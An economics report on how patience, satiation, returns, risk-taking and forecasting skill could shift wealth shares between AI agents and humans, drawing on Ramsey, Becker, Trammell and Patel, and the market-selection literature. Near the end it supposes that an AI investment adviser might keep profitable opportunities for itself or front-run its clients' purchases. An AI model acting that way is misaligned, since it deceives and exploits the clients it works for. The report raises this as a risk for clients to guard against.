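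Competition can also raise saving. In Maresca's model, households compete for future AI labour and face a kind of prisoner's dilemma, because each gains by saving more than the others but together they cannot increase the total amount of that labour. An observer who saw only their saving might conclude that they had become more patient.

### When an agent always gains by waiting

The saving rule fails for some agents. With ρ = 0 and θ = 1, the rule has wealth growing at the full return r, which leaves nothing to consume. An agent that followed it would reinvest everything forever and never obtain anything it wanted, which is the worst plan it could choose.

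For an agent that weights all years equally, no fixed fraction of wealth is the best amount to consume each year. Suppose the return is 30% and the agent consumes 2% of its wealth each year. If it consumed 1% instead, its consumption would start at half the level but grow by 29% a year instead of 28%. Its consumption would catch up after 69 years and stay ahead from then on, and its total satisfaction since the start would catch up after 139 years. The agent therefore prefers consuming 1% to consuming 2%. By the same reasoning, it prefers 0.5% to 1%, and so on without end. Yet consuming nothing is worse than any of these plans.

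This comparison uses the overtaking criterion, which economists devised because totals over an infinite future are often infinite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits it to Koopmans and von Weizsäcker. Under this criterion, one plan is better than another if its running total of satisfaction eventually moves ahead and stays ahead. The criterion can rank many plans whose totals are infinite, but in some cases no plan is best.

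Tjalling Koopmans called a related problem the "paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge". Shiell (2005), in *Population, Impartiality and Sustainability in the Neoclassical Growth Model*, explains how it arises when a planner gives every person equal weight and the population grows exponentially. Society can save up for a burst of consumption, but waiting longer always lets more people enjoy it, so the splurge never comes. Shiell avoids this by ruling out any plan in which consumption ever falls, which removes the reason to save for a splurge. For a single agent, weak satiation has the same effect as population growth, because the extra consumption in a larger, later splurge keeps its value.

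According to the economist Pavel Potužák, Mancur Olson and Martin Bailey argued in 1981 that people with no time preference would postpone all consumption forever if interest were positive. With a constant return, that conclusion also requires θ to be 1 or less. An agent with θ = 2 consumes half its income from the start. The dividing line is 1 because, as Arrow notes, satisfaction has an upper limit when θ is above 1, so even a fortune a million times larger can bring only a limited improvement. When θ is 1 or less, satisfaction has no upper limit. Ramsey avoided the problem by assuming that economic causes alone could never provide more than a finite rate of enjoyment. That assumption is plausible for humans, who have limited time and appetites, but less obviously true of an agent that can copy itself or build more of whatever it values.

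Discounting the future does not always remove the paradox. If θ is below 1, a best plan exists only when ρ is greater than r × (1 − θ). With θ = 0.5, ρ must be above 2.5% when the return is 5%, and above 15% when the return is 30%. Suppose such an agent discounts the future by 10% a year. At a return of 5%, it spends enough that its wealth shrinks by 10% a year. At a return of 30%, it always gains by waiting, so it has no best plan. In *Endogenous Growth*, Angeletos describes the same situation for a planner who could attain infinite utility because satiation is weak and the return is high, and says that the problem is then "not well-defined".

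A best plan can also fail to exist when nothing grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example by the mathematician David Gale, in which infinitely many generations share a cake that neither grows nor spoils, and the welfare of later generations is not discounted. Because extra cake is worth less to those who have more, the ideal division is equal, but dividing the cake equally among infinitely many generations gives each of them nothing.

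All of these results depend on an endless future, and most of them also depend on constant returns. Koopmans, in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, found that a simple growth model with diminishing returns has a best plan at a discount rate of zero, but not at any lower rate. A physical limit on wealth would also end the saving. In the model in *Limited factors and why optimal growth has led to destruction* (2025), highly patient agents invest until capital reaches its maximum, which takes a finite time, and then consume at a steady level. An agent could also plan only for a limited period. Nakano (2024) models a dynasty that gives full weight to everything before a planning horizon and none to anything after it, and finds that the best horizon need not be infinite even without other discounting. Rendall (2018), in *Discounting and the Paradox of the Indefinitely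 Postponed Splurge*, argues that a society that rejected discounting could not become trapped in endless saving, and that the real difficulty is that it could not foresee the end of the world.

An actual agent would have to choose a plan even if no plan were best. It might settle for one that was good enough, such as consuming a thousandth of its wealth each year. At a return of 30%, its wealth would then grow by 29.9% a year. The theory does not determine exactly how much such an agent would consume, but knowing that it would consume very little is enough to work out wealth shares.

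### What an agent could be saving for

For some goals, the value achieved is proportional to the resources spent. If an agent wants to compute as many digits of pi as possible and each digit takes the same resources, doubling the resources doubles the number of digits. Such an agent has θ = 0 and no reason to spread its consumption over time. It saves everything when the return is above its time preference, and spends everything when the return is below it. At a return of 30%, it would reinvest all its income even if it discounted the future by 10% a year, so its wealth would grow faster than that of either agent in the counterexample. Humans can also have such goals. For example, a charity may want to save as many lives as possible, and its goal is of this kind as long as the cost of saving another life does not rise.

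An agent like this would save everything until returns fell below its discount rate or it expected to lose control of its wealth. It would then spend everything, using its machines and money to compute digits of pi, and its wealth share would collapse. Until then, it would consume nothing, but its large share of wealth would give it influence over which firms got capital and what they built.

Other agents might never need to spend. An agent that values wealth for its own sake, or for the security and power it brings, gets what it wants by keeping its wealth. The Ramsey rule includes only satisfaction from consumption, so it would underestimate how much such an agent saves.

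Modest goals have the opposite effect. At a return of 30%, the wealth of an AI agent with no time preference but θ = 10 would grow by only 3% a year. The wealth of humans with a time preference of 3% and θ = 2 would grow by 13.5%, so the agent would lose wealth share to them despite being perfectly patient. If an agent could fully satisfy its goals and still had income left over, the theory would not determine what it did with the surplus. It might give the money away or leave it invested, in which case its wealth would keep growing although it had no further use for it.

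## What happens to returns as patient agents accumulate

In the saving examples so far, the return stayed constant however much anyone saved. That is reasonable for one small fortune, but the savings of a large group of patient owners add noticeably to the world's stock of machines and buildings. If production also needs human workers, each extra machine adds less output than the last, and the return falls for every owner. The return does not have to fall if machines can do all the work.

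### When production needs workers

At the end of his 1928 paper, Ramsey conjectured that if people differ in patience, society would divide into two classes, with the thrifty enjoying Bliss and the rest living at subsistence. Becker (1980) proved a version of this in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*. In Becker's model, households last forever, earn wages and cannot borrow against future wages. They all earn the same return on capital, which falls as capital accumulates. In the steady state, where nothing changes from year to year, the most patient household owns all the capital and everyone else lives on wages.

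The result follows from the Ramsey rule, under which an owner keeps its consumption constant only when the return equals its time preference. The owner accumulates capital when the return is higher and consumes some of its capital each year when the return is lower. Two owners with different time preferences therefore cannot both hold capital in a steady state. The more patient owner saves until the return has fallen to its own time preference, by which time the other has consumed all its capital.

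Suppose capital always earns a third of income and loses 5% of its value each year, and that humans discount the future at 3% and AI agents at 1%. If everyone discounted at 3%, capital would have to yield 8% before depreciation, and the capital stock would equal 4.2 years of output (one third divided by 0.08). With AI agents, the return after depreciation falls to 1%, the yield before depreciation falls to 6%, and the stock grows to 5.6 years of output. In the Cobb–Douglas production function, the standard formula when capital's share is constant, output per worker is proportional to the square root of the ratio of capital to output. Output and wages are therefore about 15% higher than if everyone discounted at 3%.

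AI agents hold all the wealth in this steady state, but at a return of 1% they get only about 8% of all consumption. Humans get the other 92%, but they consume about 3% less than they would if everyone discounted at 3% and humans owned all the capital, because their higher wages don't quite replace the lost capital income.

This outcome would take centuries. As long as humans own much of the capital, the return stays close to 3%, because at a much lower return they would consume their capital faster, and the resulting scarcity would push the return back up. At that return and with θ = 2, AI-held wealth grows by about 1% a year. AI agents that start with 1% of the capital would need roughly 390 years to own half of it.

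Satiation (θ) affects who ends up with the capital only if technical progress makes the economy grow. When consumption grows at a rate g, an owner keeps pace only if the return is at least ρ + θ × g, so the owner with the lowest value of that sum ends up with all the capital. Suppose one agent has ρ = 0 and θ = 2, and another has ρ = 2% and θ = 1. If the economy grows by 1% a year, the first needs a return of 2% and the second needs 3%, so the first outlasts the second. If the economy grows by 3%, the first needs 6% and the second needs 5%, so the first ends up with nothing even though it has no time preference.

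### Why it matters whether humans can borrow

Humans keep their wages in Becker's steady state only because they cannot borrow against them. At a return of 1%, people with ρ = 3% and θ = 2 want to consume a lot now and have their consumption fall by 1% a year. Once they have spent their capital, they can do this only by borrowing, presumably from AI agents. If lenders set no limit, human wealth would become negative, repayments would take a growing share of wages, and human consumption would shrink towards zero.

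That outcome would be closer to Ramsey's picture of a class at subsistence than to Becker's result. In practice, borrowers can go bankrupt and cannot legally sell themselves into servitude, so lenders have good reason to refuse loans on this scale.

In *On Ramsey's Conjecture* (2013), Tapan Mitra and Gerhard Sorger treat time as continuous, as Ramsey did, and rule out borrowing. They prove that the economy always converges to the steady state, and that the most patient household owns all the capital after a finite time. In models that divide time into separate periods, the capital stock may never settle. *Ramsey Equilibrium with Liberal Borrowing* gives an example in which households can borrow against two periods of future wages and the economy alternates between two states.

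### When machines can do all the work

In a December 2025 essay, Trammell and Patel argue that falling returns used to keep wealth accumulation from increasing inequality without limit, and that full automation will end this. They are responding to the economist Thomas Piketty, who argued that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past. When the rich accumulated machines, the workers needed to operate them became relatively scarce. Wages rose and returns fell, so capital's share of income did not keep growing.

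Trammell and Patel use "full automation" to mean that machines could make every good and service, or a close substitute for it, and that capital is abundant. People might still work, perhaps for high wages, but production would not depend on them. Doubling the number of machines could then double output, including the output of new machines. Output is proportional to capital, so the return on capital stays the same however much anyone saves.

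Suppose that 100 units of capital produce 25 a year and lose 5 to depreciation, so the return is 20%. If θ = 2 for everyone and wages are negligible, the wealth of humans who discount at 3% grows by 8.5% a year and that of AI agents who discount at 1% grows by 9.5%. Human wealth keeps doubling about every eight years, but its share of total wealth falls towards zero. AI agents that start with 1% of all wealth hold half after 460 years.

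If production needs workers, humans end up with no wealth, but their wages leave them with 92% of all consumption. Under full automation, human wealth keeps growing, but humans have to live off it, so their share of consumption falls along with their share of wealth.

Mistakes also become harder to undo. A family that spends its whole fortune can start again if its members earn wages. Trammell and Patel argue that in an automated world, neither the family nor its heirs could ever recover.

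### Between the two cases

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), to measure how easily machines replace workers. If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of equipment and firms respond by using 20% more equipment per worker, the elasticity is 2. Capital and labour are gross substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and gross complements if it is below 1.

The usual production function with a constant elasticity is

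output = [a × K^((σ − 1)/σ) + b × L^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

where K is capital, L is labour, and a and b are constants that reflect how productive each is. As capital per worker grows, the yield on an extra unit of capital always falls. If σ is 1 or less, it falls towards zero. If σ is above 1, it never falls below a^(σ/(σ − 1)). Even so, an owner keeps accumulating forever only if this floor is higher than depreciation plus the owner's time preference.

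The table repeats the earlier example, with time preferences of 3% and 1%, for different elasticities. In every row, capital earns a third of income at a return of 3%, and humans eventually own nothing.

| Elasticity | Capital's long-run share of income | Wages compared with a world where everyone discounts at 3% | Humans' share of consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29% | 14% higher | 94% |
| 1 | 33% | 15% higher | 92% |
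| 2 | 44% | 20% higher | 88% |
| 3 | 59% | 28% higher | 80% |
| 4 | 79% | 47% higher | 61% |
| 5 | approaches 100% | rise without limit | approaches 0% |

AI agents therefore accumulate forever only if the elasticity is above about 4.8, not just above 1. With an elasticity of 2, the return before depreciation falls toward 2.7%, which does not cover depreciation. With an elasticity of 5, the return after depreciation never falls below 1.1%, so AI agents keep accumulating while humans live on wages that rise more slowly than output. Humans stop accumulating at any elasticity, because even if machines replaced workers perfectly, the return after depreciation would be exactly 3%.

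These numbers assume that machines become easier to substitute for workers but no more productive. If each unit of capital did the work of five, the floor on returns at an elasticity of 2 would be 13% instead of 2.7%. After depreciation, both groups would earn more than 8%, so both would grow richer forever. Whether returns stay high therefore depends on both how productive machines become and how well they replace workers.

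Wages rise in every row, even where labour's share of income falls. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) show that automation can have a similar effect. They prove that, in a competitive economy with constant returns to scale, wages are highest at a labour share that depends only on capital per worker. If labour's share is above that level, further automation raises wages while reducing the share.

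### The evidence and Albrecht's reply

Trammell and Patel give several reasons for thinking that capital and labour have been complements. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies published between 1961 and 2017, which finds that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. Among countries at the technological frontier, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares, which in the table happens only when the elasticity is below 1. Inventors also mostly try to save labour, which makes sense if labour limits production.

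Piketty's evidence on the other side comes from mid-twentieth-century Britain and France, which had less capital relative to output than before or since, yet capital's share of income dipped instead of rising. Trammell and Patel suggest that heavy regulation of capital at the time could explain this. They also cite research in which the pattern reverses after excluding housing and correcting for depreciation and prices.

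The historical evidence seems strong, but it is a weak guide to machines that can do everything a worker does. In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) show how an economy could move from one case to the other. In their model, production consists of many tasks that either labour or capital can do. Doing a task generates data that make machines better at it. Even if the tasks are strong complements, so that a shortage of one holds back the rest, machines can eventually take over almost all of them. When the model also lets capital accumulate, growth becomes explosive and wages stagnate in the long run. An economist who estimated the elasticity early in this process could therefore correctly find that capital and labour were complements at that time.

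Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI may make it easy to substitute capital for labour, but argues that Trammell and Patel jump from there to an extreme case. Capital's share could rise to 70% or 80% and stay there, as it does in the table at an elasticity of 4. For labour's share to approach zero while workers are still worth something, the return on capital must stay above what savers require, however much capital accumulates. A shortage of land or energy could prevent that.

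Albrecht also argues that fast progress makes machines obsolete sooner. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year and savers require a 3% return after depreciation, capital must yield more than 33% for growth to continue, however much capital there is. The depreciation figure is plausible, since Trammell and Patel themselves cite an estimate of 30% a year for graphics processors. At such rates, patience would hardly affect whether growth continued, because AI agents that discounted at 1% would need a yield of 31% instead of 33%.

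But most of that depreciation would come from better machines, which also let savers buy more. Suppose a machine loses 25% of its value in a year because a new one does the same work for 25% less. The same money then buys a third more capacity. Albrecht compares the 33% with a fixed limit on the yield, but the yield per unit of money would rise by a third each year if the machines' output kept its value. Obsolescence stops accumulation only if that output loses value about as fast as the machines get cheaper.

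Even if Albrecht is right about the distant future, a few decades of high returns would also be enough to change wealth shares. In the previous section's example with a return of 30%, an AI agent with θ = 1 went from 1% of total wealth to half in 32 years, when humans had θ = 2 and the same time preference.

If land eventually became the limit, returns would fall again, as in Becker's model. Trammell and Patel put natural resources' share of income at about 5% today and expect it to approach 100% if robot factories and solar panels ever fill the world. Land would protect impatient humans less than wages do, because they can sell their land. A plot that earns 1 a year forever is worth about 33 to an owner with constant consumption who discounts at 3%, but 100 to one who discounts at 1%. So the humans would sell their land to the AI agents and spend the money.

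### What the return can buy

The analysis so far assumes that one unit of output could become either a machine or something to consume. The economist Alex Imas and Trammell dropped this assumption in an interview with Patel, *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*. Machines might multiply while their price collapses relative to things that only humans can supply, such as a live ballet. In Trammell's example, one robot becomes 100 robots within a year, a return of roughly 10,000% in robots. If the price of a robot in ballet tickets fell by 99% over that year, the 100 robots could be traded for only as many tickets as the first robot could have been at the start, and the return in tickets would be zero.

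An AI agent that wants computing power and a person who wants to watch ballet could therefore own the same assets and face very different returns. Under the Ramsey rule, the person may still save as much as the AI agent or more. Suppose the return is 30% in machines and human services become 25% more expensive each year in terms of machines. With ρ = 1% and θ = 2, a person who wants only services faces a return of 4% (1.30 divided by 1.25) and plans for 1.5% more services each year. To pay for them, the person's wealth measured in machines has to grow by about 27% a year. An AI agent with the same ρ and θ that wants only what machines make would grow its wealth by 14.5% a year. With θ = 1, both would save at the same rate.

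Whether owners become satiated matters more than the price itself. Trammell argues that if one owner soon has enough of what machines make and another never does, the second will save more and eventually hold most of the wealth. Income would then go mainly to whatever that owner buys. Patel adds that people might keep paying one another for services, but would also buy machine-made goods from an economy that buys nothing from them. If AI owners bought no human services, humans could pay for those goods only out of what they owned.

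Labour's share of income could still stay high if people soon wanted no more of anything machines make. The number of transistors in the world has grown at least a trillionfold, yet according to research that Patel cites, computing's share of the economy has fallen. But Patel notes that renting an H100, an AI processor made by Nvidia, costs more than it did three years ago, because better AI models have made computing more valuable.

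Trammell expects machines to keep creating new things to buy. A Mongolian economist in 1400 might have predicted that people would soon have enough yurts and yogurt and spend the rest of their income on singers. Imas makes no forecast because economists lack data on how much people would pay to keep a human involved in a service. In one of Imas's experiments, people valued an art print much more if a person rather than AI had made it, but much of that premium disappeared when there were 500 copies.

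### Paying for the transition

Automating production takes a lot of investment, and at first some of the money has to come from workers' savings. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) ask when the economy reaches "breakaway", the point at which income from machines can pay for further automation without those savings. Their model distinguishes ordinary capital from artificial labour, which does human work but can be accumulated like machines. It assumes a fixed saving rate for each type of income.

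Edhan and Hellman derive conditions rather than estimates, but an example shows why patience matters. Suppose capital earns a third of output, and maintaining and extending automation costs a fifth of output. If machine owners save 30% of their income, their savings cover that cost, and breakaway comes, when artificial labour earns half of all labour income, human and artificial. If they save 60%, their savings cover it before artificial labour earns anything. Patient AI owners could therefore bring about full automation sooner, and with it the conditions in which returns stop falling.

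In this model, when capital earns a third of output, more artificial labour raises human labour income if the elasticity of substitution between human and artificial labour is below 3, and lowers it if the elasticity is above 3. Breakaway can happen while many tasks still need people, so workers' savings could become unimportant well before their labour does.

Returns might change even earlier, as soon as people expect automation. In Maresca's model, where households accumulate wealth to secure a share of future AI labour, productivity growth jumps from 1.8% to 30% a year when automation arrives. Before then, interest rates depend on when households expect automation. The one-year rate is 9.85% using dates based on forecasts by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, and 16.34% using those from the forecasting site Metaculus, which put more weight on the near future.

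The yield on machines falls during the same period because households begin by saving around 80% of output. They accept the lower yield because owning capital, unlike owning bonds, also gives them a claim to future AI labour. Maresca calls these saving rates extreme and expects real households to respond less. Without the competition for AI labour, households in the model at first consume more than the economy produces because they expect to be much richer later.

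All households in Maresca's model are identical, so nobody gains wealth share before automation arrives. If some were more patient, those households would probably enter the automated economy with more capital and therefore more AI labour. Humans who ran down their savings beforehand would have less capital and a smaller claim on the AI labour that replaced their own.

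## Differences in returns, risk-taking and forecasting skill

So far, this report has assumed that every owner earns the same return. But some people invest better than others, and AI agents might invest better than most people. In the Ramsey rule, growth = (r − ρ)/θ, an extra percentage point of return (r) adds as much growth as one point less of time preference (ρ). With equal θ, the wealth of a human who discounts the future at 4% and earns 8% grows as fast as that of an AI agent that discounts at 1% and earns 5%.

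### Why the rich earn more

Richer households tend to earn higher returns. Fagereng and colleagues (2020) found this in Norwegian administrative data, even within the same type of asset. Best and Dogra (2023), in *Capital Management and Wealth Inequality*, attribute this to the cost of managing money, which doesn't grow in proportion to the amount managed. If full-time research adds five percentage points to the annual return, it brings in $50 million a year on $1 billion but only $500 on $10,000, which is less than the small investor would earn in an ordinary job.

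Bach and colleagues (2020) found that richer households in Sweden also earn higher returns, but largely because they take more risk. An AI agent with little money would gain nothing from economies of scale, but it could take as much risk as a billionaire.

Best and Dogra put the management cost into a model where production needs workers and households are equally patient and differ only in initial wealth. The rich manage their capital full time and earn more on it. They end up owning all the capital, as the most patient household does in Becker's model, and everyone else lives on wages.

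Smaller differences in returns can make wealth more unequal in this model. Someone who could earn $100,000 in a job needs a fortune of $2 million to justify managing it full-time if doing so adds five percentage points to the return, but $20 million if it adds only half a point. When the gain is smaller, all the capital is therefore in fewer, larger fortunes. Best and Dogra warn that automated advisers and other cheap financial services could have this effect.

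An AI agent might do the research much more cheaply than a person. If the computing cost $10,000 a year and the research raised annual returns by five percentage points, it would pay for itself on any fortune above $200,000. But a human who could rent the agent would face the same threshold, so cheap research favours AI owners only over people who can't or don't use it.

Large investors can also buy assets that small ones cannot. Fast-growing young firms are usually private, so their gains go mainly to founders, early employees and big investors. According to Trammell and Patel, private firms' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19% today. They attribute this mainly to more of a firm's value now lying in things like secret technology, which outsiders struggle to price. They add that if a few people owned nearly everything, firms would have little reason to go public,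 because other investors would have little money to offer.

This barrier seems modest at its present size. If private firms make up 19% of capital and earn ten percentage points more than listed ones, an investor who owns a proportional share of all firms earns 1.9 points more than one who owns just the listed firms. The barrier depends on wealth, so a small AI agent would face it too, unless the agent founded a private firm and was allowed to keep its shares.

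Many people miss out on far more because they own no shares in firms. Trammell and Patel report that 42% of Americans held no stocks in 2022, and that real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of the population. They expect automation to raise the income from firms but add little to the income from ordinary houses.

People with savings can avoid much of this disadvantage by buying an index fund, which holds a small piece of every company on a list. Patel worries that owning a slice of the whole economy is becoming harder as a few private companies capture more of the gains. Trammell replies that owning such a slice is "already not that hard", because well under 20% of the value of US companies, excluding tiny ones, is private, and expects OpenAI and Anthropic to go public soon.

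### How much risk to take

Suppose that shares earn an average of 6 percentage points a year more than a safe loan, with a volatility of 20%. Volatility is the standard deviation of yearly returns. Risk slows the growth of a typical fortune, because a percentage loss does more damage than an equal percentage gain repairs. A fortune that gains 50% and then loses 50% ends up 25% below where it started. If an owner keeps a fraction f of its wealth in shares, they add approximately

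f × m − ½ × f² × v²

to its yearly growth, where m is the excess return (6%) and v is the volatility. A fraction above 100% means that the owner borrows at the safe rate to buy more shares.

| Wealth in shares | Points added to yearly growth | Chance of ever falling to half of what the safe loan would have given |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 | 3% |
| 100% | 4 | 25% |
| 150% | 4.5 | 50% |
| 200% | 4 | 71% |
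| 300% | 0 | 100% |

Growth is highest when the fraction of wealth held in shares is f = m/v², which is 150% here. Investors call this the Kelly rule, after the engineer John Kelly. The wealth of an owner who holds only half of it in shares grows two percentage points a year more slowly than this maximum. If AI agents' wealth grew faster than humans' by that amount, and they differed in no other way, AI agents that started with 1% of all wealth would typically need 230 years to own half.

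Given enough time, an owner who follows the Kelly rule will almost certainly overtake one who keeps any other fixed fraction in shares, but this can take a very long time. In this example, the Kelly investor has a 38% chance of still being behind the half-invested one after ten years, and a 16% chance after a hundred. The rule also assumes that the investor knows the true excess return and volatility, and that neither changes.

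Most owners would not want to follow the Kelly rule. The investment firm Elm Wealth (2017) gives a more general formula, the "Merton Rule", which divides the Kelly fraction by the investor's risk aversion. Under this formula, an investor with a risk aversion of 3 would put 52% of their wealth in shares if the excess return were 4% and the volatility 16%. In the standard theory, risk aversion and satiation are the same number, because an owner who gets little out of extra consumption also gets little out of winning a bet. An owner with θ = 1 therefore follows the Kelly rule, while one with θ = 3 puts a third as much in shares, which is the half-invested position in the table.

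An owner can also take too much risk. An owner with θ = 0.5 would put 300% of its wealth in shares, and its typical growth would be no higher than from safe loans. The agent that wants to compute as many digits of pi as possible has θ = 0, so it would borrow as much as anyone would lend it. It cares only about the average number of digits, and a tiny chance of an enormous fortune can make that average very high. Even if the agent saved everything it earned, it would almost certainly go broke.

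A group of bold agents could do better than its typical member. At 300%, the average fortune grows 18 percentage points faster than a safe loan even though the typical one gains nothing, because a few winners become extremely rich. If thousands of agents made unrelated bets, the winners could keep the group's share of wealth growing for a while. But copies of the same AI model would probably make similar bets and lose their money together.

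The extra growth from taking risk also shrinks as risk-tolerant owners get richer, because they need others to lend them money to buy shares. If nearly all wealth belonged to owners with θ = 1 and volatility stayed at 20%, the excess return would have to fall to 4%, the level at which they would want 100% of their wealth in shares. An investor with θ = 3 would then lose only 0.9 percentage points of growth a year through caution, instead of 2.

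### Forecasting and the survival index

The Kelly rule requires knowing the odds, and some investors know them better than others. The market selection hypothesis is the idea that markets eventually ruin investors with wrong beliefs. *Survival and long-run dynamics with heterogeneous beliefs under recursive preferences* (Borovička, 2011) traces it to Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman in the early 1950s.

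For example, two investors with θ = 1 bet against each other on every toss of a fair coin. One knows the odds, and the other believes that heads comes up 60% of the time. Each divides its money between heads and tails in proportion to the probabilities it believes. Each head raises the mistaken investor's wealth relative to the other's by 20%, and each tail lowers it by 20%, so a head and a tail together lower it by 4%. After 50 heads and 50 tails, the mistaken investor's relative wealth is 13% of what it was at the start.

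Sandroni (2000) and Blume and Easley (2006) proved general versions of this result for investors with the same discount rate. They assumed complete markets, in which people can bet on every possible event, and an economy whose output stays within fixed limits. Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, allowed for growth and for investors with different preferences. Yan assigned each investor a survival index and proved that only the one with the lowest index survives, meaning that its share does not shrink towards zero. Cvitanić, Jouini and colleagues (2011), in *Financial Markets Equilibrium with Heterogeneous Agents*, analyse the same model and give the formula, which in the notation used here is

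survival index = ρ + θ × g + ½ × δ²

where g is the economy's typical growth rate, equal to average growth minus half its variance. The forecasting error, δ (delta), is the investor's error about average growth divided by the volatility of growth. The sum ρ + θ × g is the return that an owner needs to keep pace with a growing economy, as in the previous section. The remaining term is the cost of bad forecasts.

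An error of 0.2 adds ½ × 0.04, or 0.02, to the index, as much as two percentage points of time preference. In the example with shares, an agent with this error expects an excess return of 10% or 2% instead of the true 6%. If θ = 1, the optimist puts 250% of its wealth in shares and the pessimist puts 50%. Either choice adds 2.5 points to growth, two fewer than the Kelly rule adds. Because the formula squares the error, an error of 0.1 adds only half a point to the index, while an error of 0.4 adds eight.

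The table gives the index for four owners in an economy that typically grows by 2% a year.

| Owner | ρ | θ | δ | Survival index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent, accurate | 0% | 2 | 0 | 4% |
| AI agent, inaccurate | 0% | 2 | 0.3 | 8.5% |
| Human, accurate | 3% | 2 | 0 | 7% |
| Human, accurate and less easily satiated | 3% | 1 | 0 | 5% |

The accurate AI agent eventually owns everything. Without that agent, both humans would outlast the inaccurate one, even though it does not discount the future.

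Trusting a signal too much can hurt an investor more than ignoring it. *Market selection with learning and catching up with the Joneses* (Muraviev, 2011) includes a public signal that is correlated with changes in economic growth. In one example, the true correlation is 0.5, and an investor who dismisses the signal as noise outlasts one who believes the correlation is above about 0.89. An AI agent that read too much into the news could therefore lose out to people who ignored it.

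People seem slow to correct their errors. In *Correlated Beliefs*, Choukhmane and Earnest (2026) surveyed the same American adults twice and found substantial persistence in their expectations. People's knowledge can also be lost when they die. In the model in *Heterogeneous Beliefs with Finite-Lived Agents* (Brown and Rogers, 2009), heirs inherit money but not knowledge, so investors never become certain how an asset behaves. An AI agent that passed its records to its successor would lose much less of what it had learned.

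### How reliable market selection is

An accurate investor can take centuries to overtake a less accurate one with the same preferences. Majumdar (2026) proves in *Physical Extinction and Long-Run Pricing under Time-Varying Beliefs* that the less accurate investor's consumption typically falls relative to the other's at a yearly rate of δ²/(2θ). With δ = 0.2 and θ = 1, that rate is 2% a year, so an accurate investor who starts with 1% of all consumption would take about 230 years to reach half. With θ = 2, it would take about 460 years.

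Investors lose wealth to better forecasters much faster when they can make mistakes about many assets. In a calibration in *Market Selection and Welfare in a Multi-asset Economy* (Fedyk, Heyerdahl-Larsen and Walden, 2013), an investor who misjudges expected returns by 20% loses almost 95% of their wealth in about 25 years. That is a growth gap of roughly 12 percentage points a year, far larger than ordinary differences in patience produce. Small mistakes can add up to a gap this large. Unrelated errors of 0.1 about each of 24 assets reduce annual growth by half a point each, or 12 points together.

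Humans could avoid most of these losses by indexing, because an index fund doesn't bet on one company against another. Dindo and Massari (2020) find in *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* that when traders learn from market prices, those prices can become more accurate than the best individual trader. Research by He and Shi shows that when active investors hold wrong beliefs or lack information, switching to an index portfolio can benefit even the one with the most accurate beliefs.

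Blume and Easley found that when markets are incomplete, wealth does not always shift toward people with more accurate beliefs. People may lose no money from a mistaken belief if no asset lets others bet against it, and an unfounded fear of poverty can even increase someone's wealth share by making them save more.

Optimism can also offset an investor's caution about holding shares, but it can lead them to consume more too. Suppose an investor with θ = 3 expects shares to earn an excess return of 10% when the true figure is 6%. They put 83% of their wealth in shares instead of 50%, so their portfolio grows 1.1 points a year faster. But because they expect to be richer, they also consume an extra 1.8% of their wealth each year. Their wealth therefore grows 0.7 points a year more slowly than if they had expected the true return.

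In the standard theory, the extra consumption always outweighs the gain from riskier investing. Borovička drops the assumption that a single number, θ, describes both how much an investor dislikes risk and how readily they postpone consumption. If the optimist consumed the same fraction of wealth whatever they expected, they would keep the full 1.1 points. Borovička proves that investors with wrong beliefs can then survive alongside accurate ones, and in some cases end up with all the wealth. Dindo (2017) goes further in *Survival in Speculative Markets*, concluding that the market selection hypothesis generally fails even when markets are complete.

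*The Dynamics of Leverage and the Belief Distribution of Wealth* (2023) finds that wealth drifts towards optimists when investors are more risk-averse than the Kelly rule assumes, and towards pessimists when they are indifferent to risk. Investors with accurate beliefs do best when risk aversion matches the Kelly rule (θ = 1). How much an AI agent gains from better forecasts therefore depends partly on how much risk it is willing to take.

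### Hiring an AI investor

Humans may not need to forecast as well as AI agents if they can hire AI advisers. Trammell and Patel predict that persistent savers will become richer than others, assuming that the best AI advisers make everyone's investment decisions. In that case, better forecasting gives AI agents no advantage, but clients still have to pay their advisers and trust them.

A yearly fee of 1% of wealth changes the client's growth rate from (r − ρ)/θ to (r − 1% − ρ)/θ, just as an extra percentage point of time preference would. The client's wealth grows one point more slowly if θ = 1, but only half a point more slowly if θ = 2, because the client also consumes less. Best and Dogra cite research showing that fees on US equity funds fell from over 2% in 1980 to around 1% in 2007. Competition between AI advisers could push fees much lower, since running another copy of an adviser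 should cost little compared with a large fortune.

The effect on wealth shares also depends on who receives the fee. If it goes to a company with human shareholders, humans as a group lose only what the company spends on computing and other costs. But if AI agents could keep their fees, the fees would transfer wealth from humans to the agents. Suppose that humans own 99% of all wealth and pay 1% of their wealth each year to such agents, and that the two groups' wealth would otherwise grow equally fast. The agents' wealth would nearly double in the first year from fees alone, and they would own half of all wealth after 68 years. If the fee slowed the growth of human wealth without going to the agents, they would take 460 years to reach half.

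An adviser that invests its own money, or works for a company with its own interests, may not give clients its best ideas. It could keep the most profitable small opportunities for itself. It could also buy a stock before recommending it, then sell after its clients' purchases raise the price.

Clients would struggle to detect this from their returns. If a portfolio has a volatility of 20%, a client would need about 400 years of results to tell whether a loss of two percentage points a year was due to the adviser or bad luck, using the common test of two standard errors. Comparing the portfolio with an index fund removes market-wide swings. If the difference between the two returns has a standard deviation of 5%, 25 years are enough, which is still most of a working life. A client could ask a second AI system to check each decision, but this would help little if both systems had the same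 flaws or the same owner.

Index funds limit how much a bad adviser can cost a client. A fund's rule for choosing companies is public, so the client needs little skill to check that the fund follows it. Someone who distrusts every AI adviser can still earn close to the average return on listed companies. They give up the profits from private firms and from better forecasts, but they avoid betting against investors who know more than they do.

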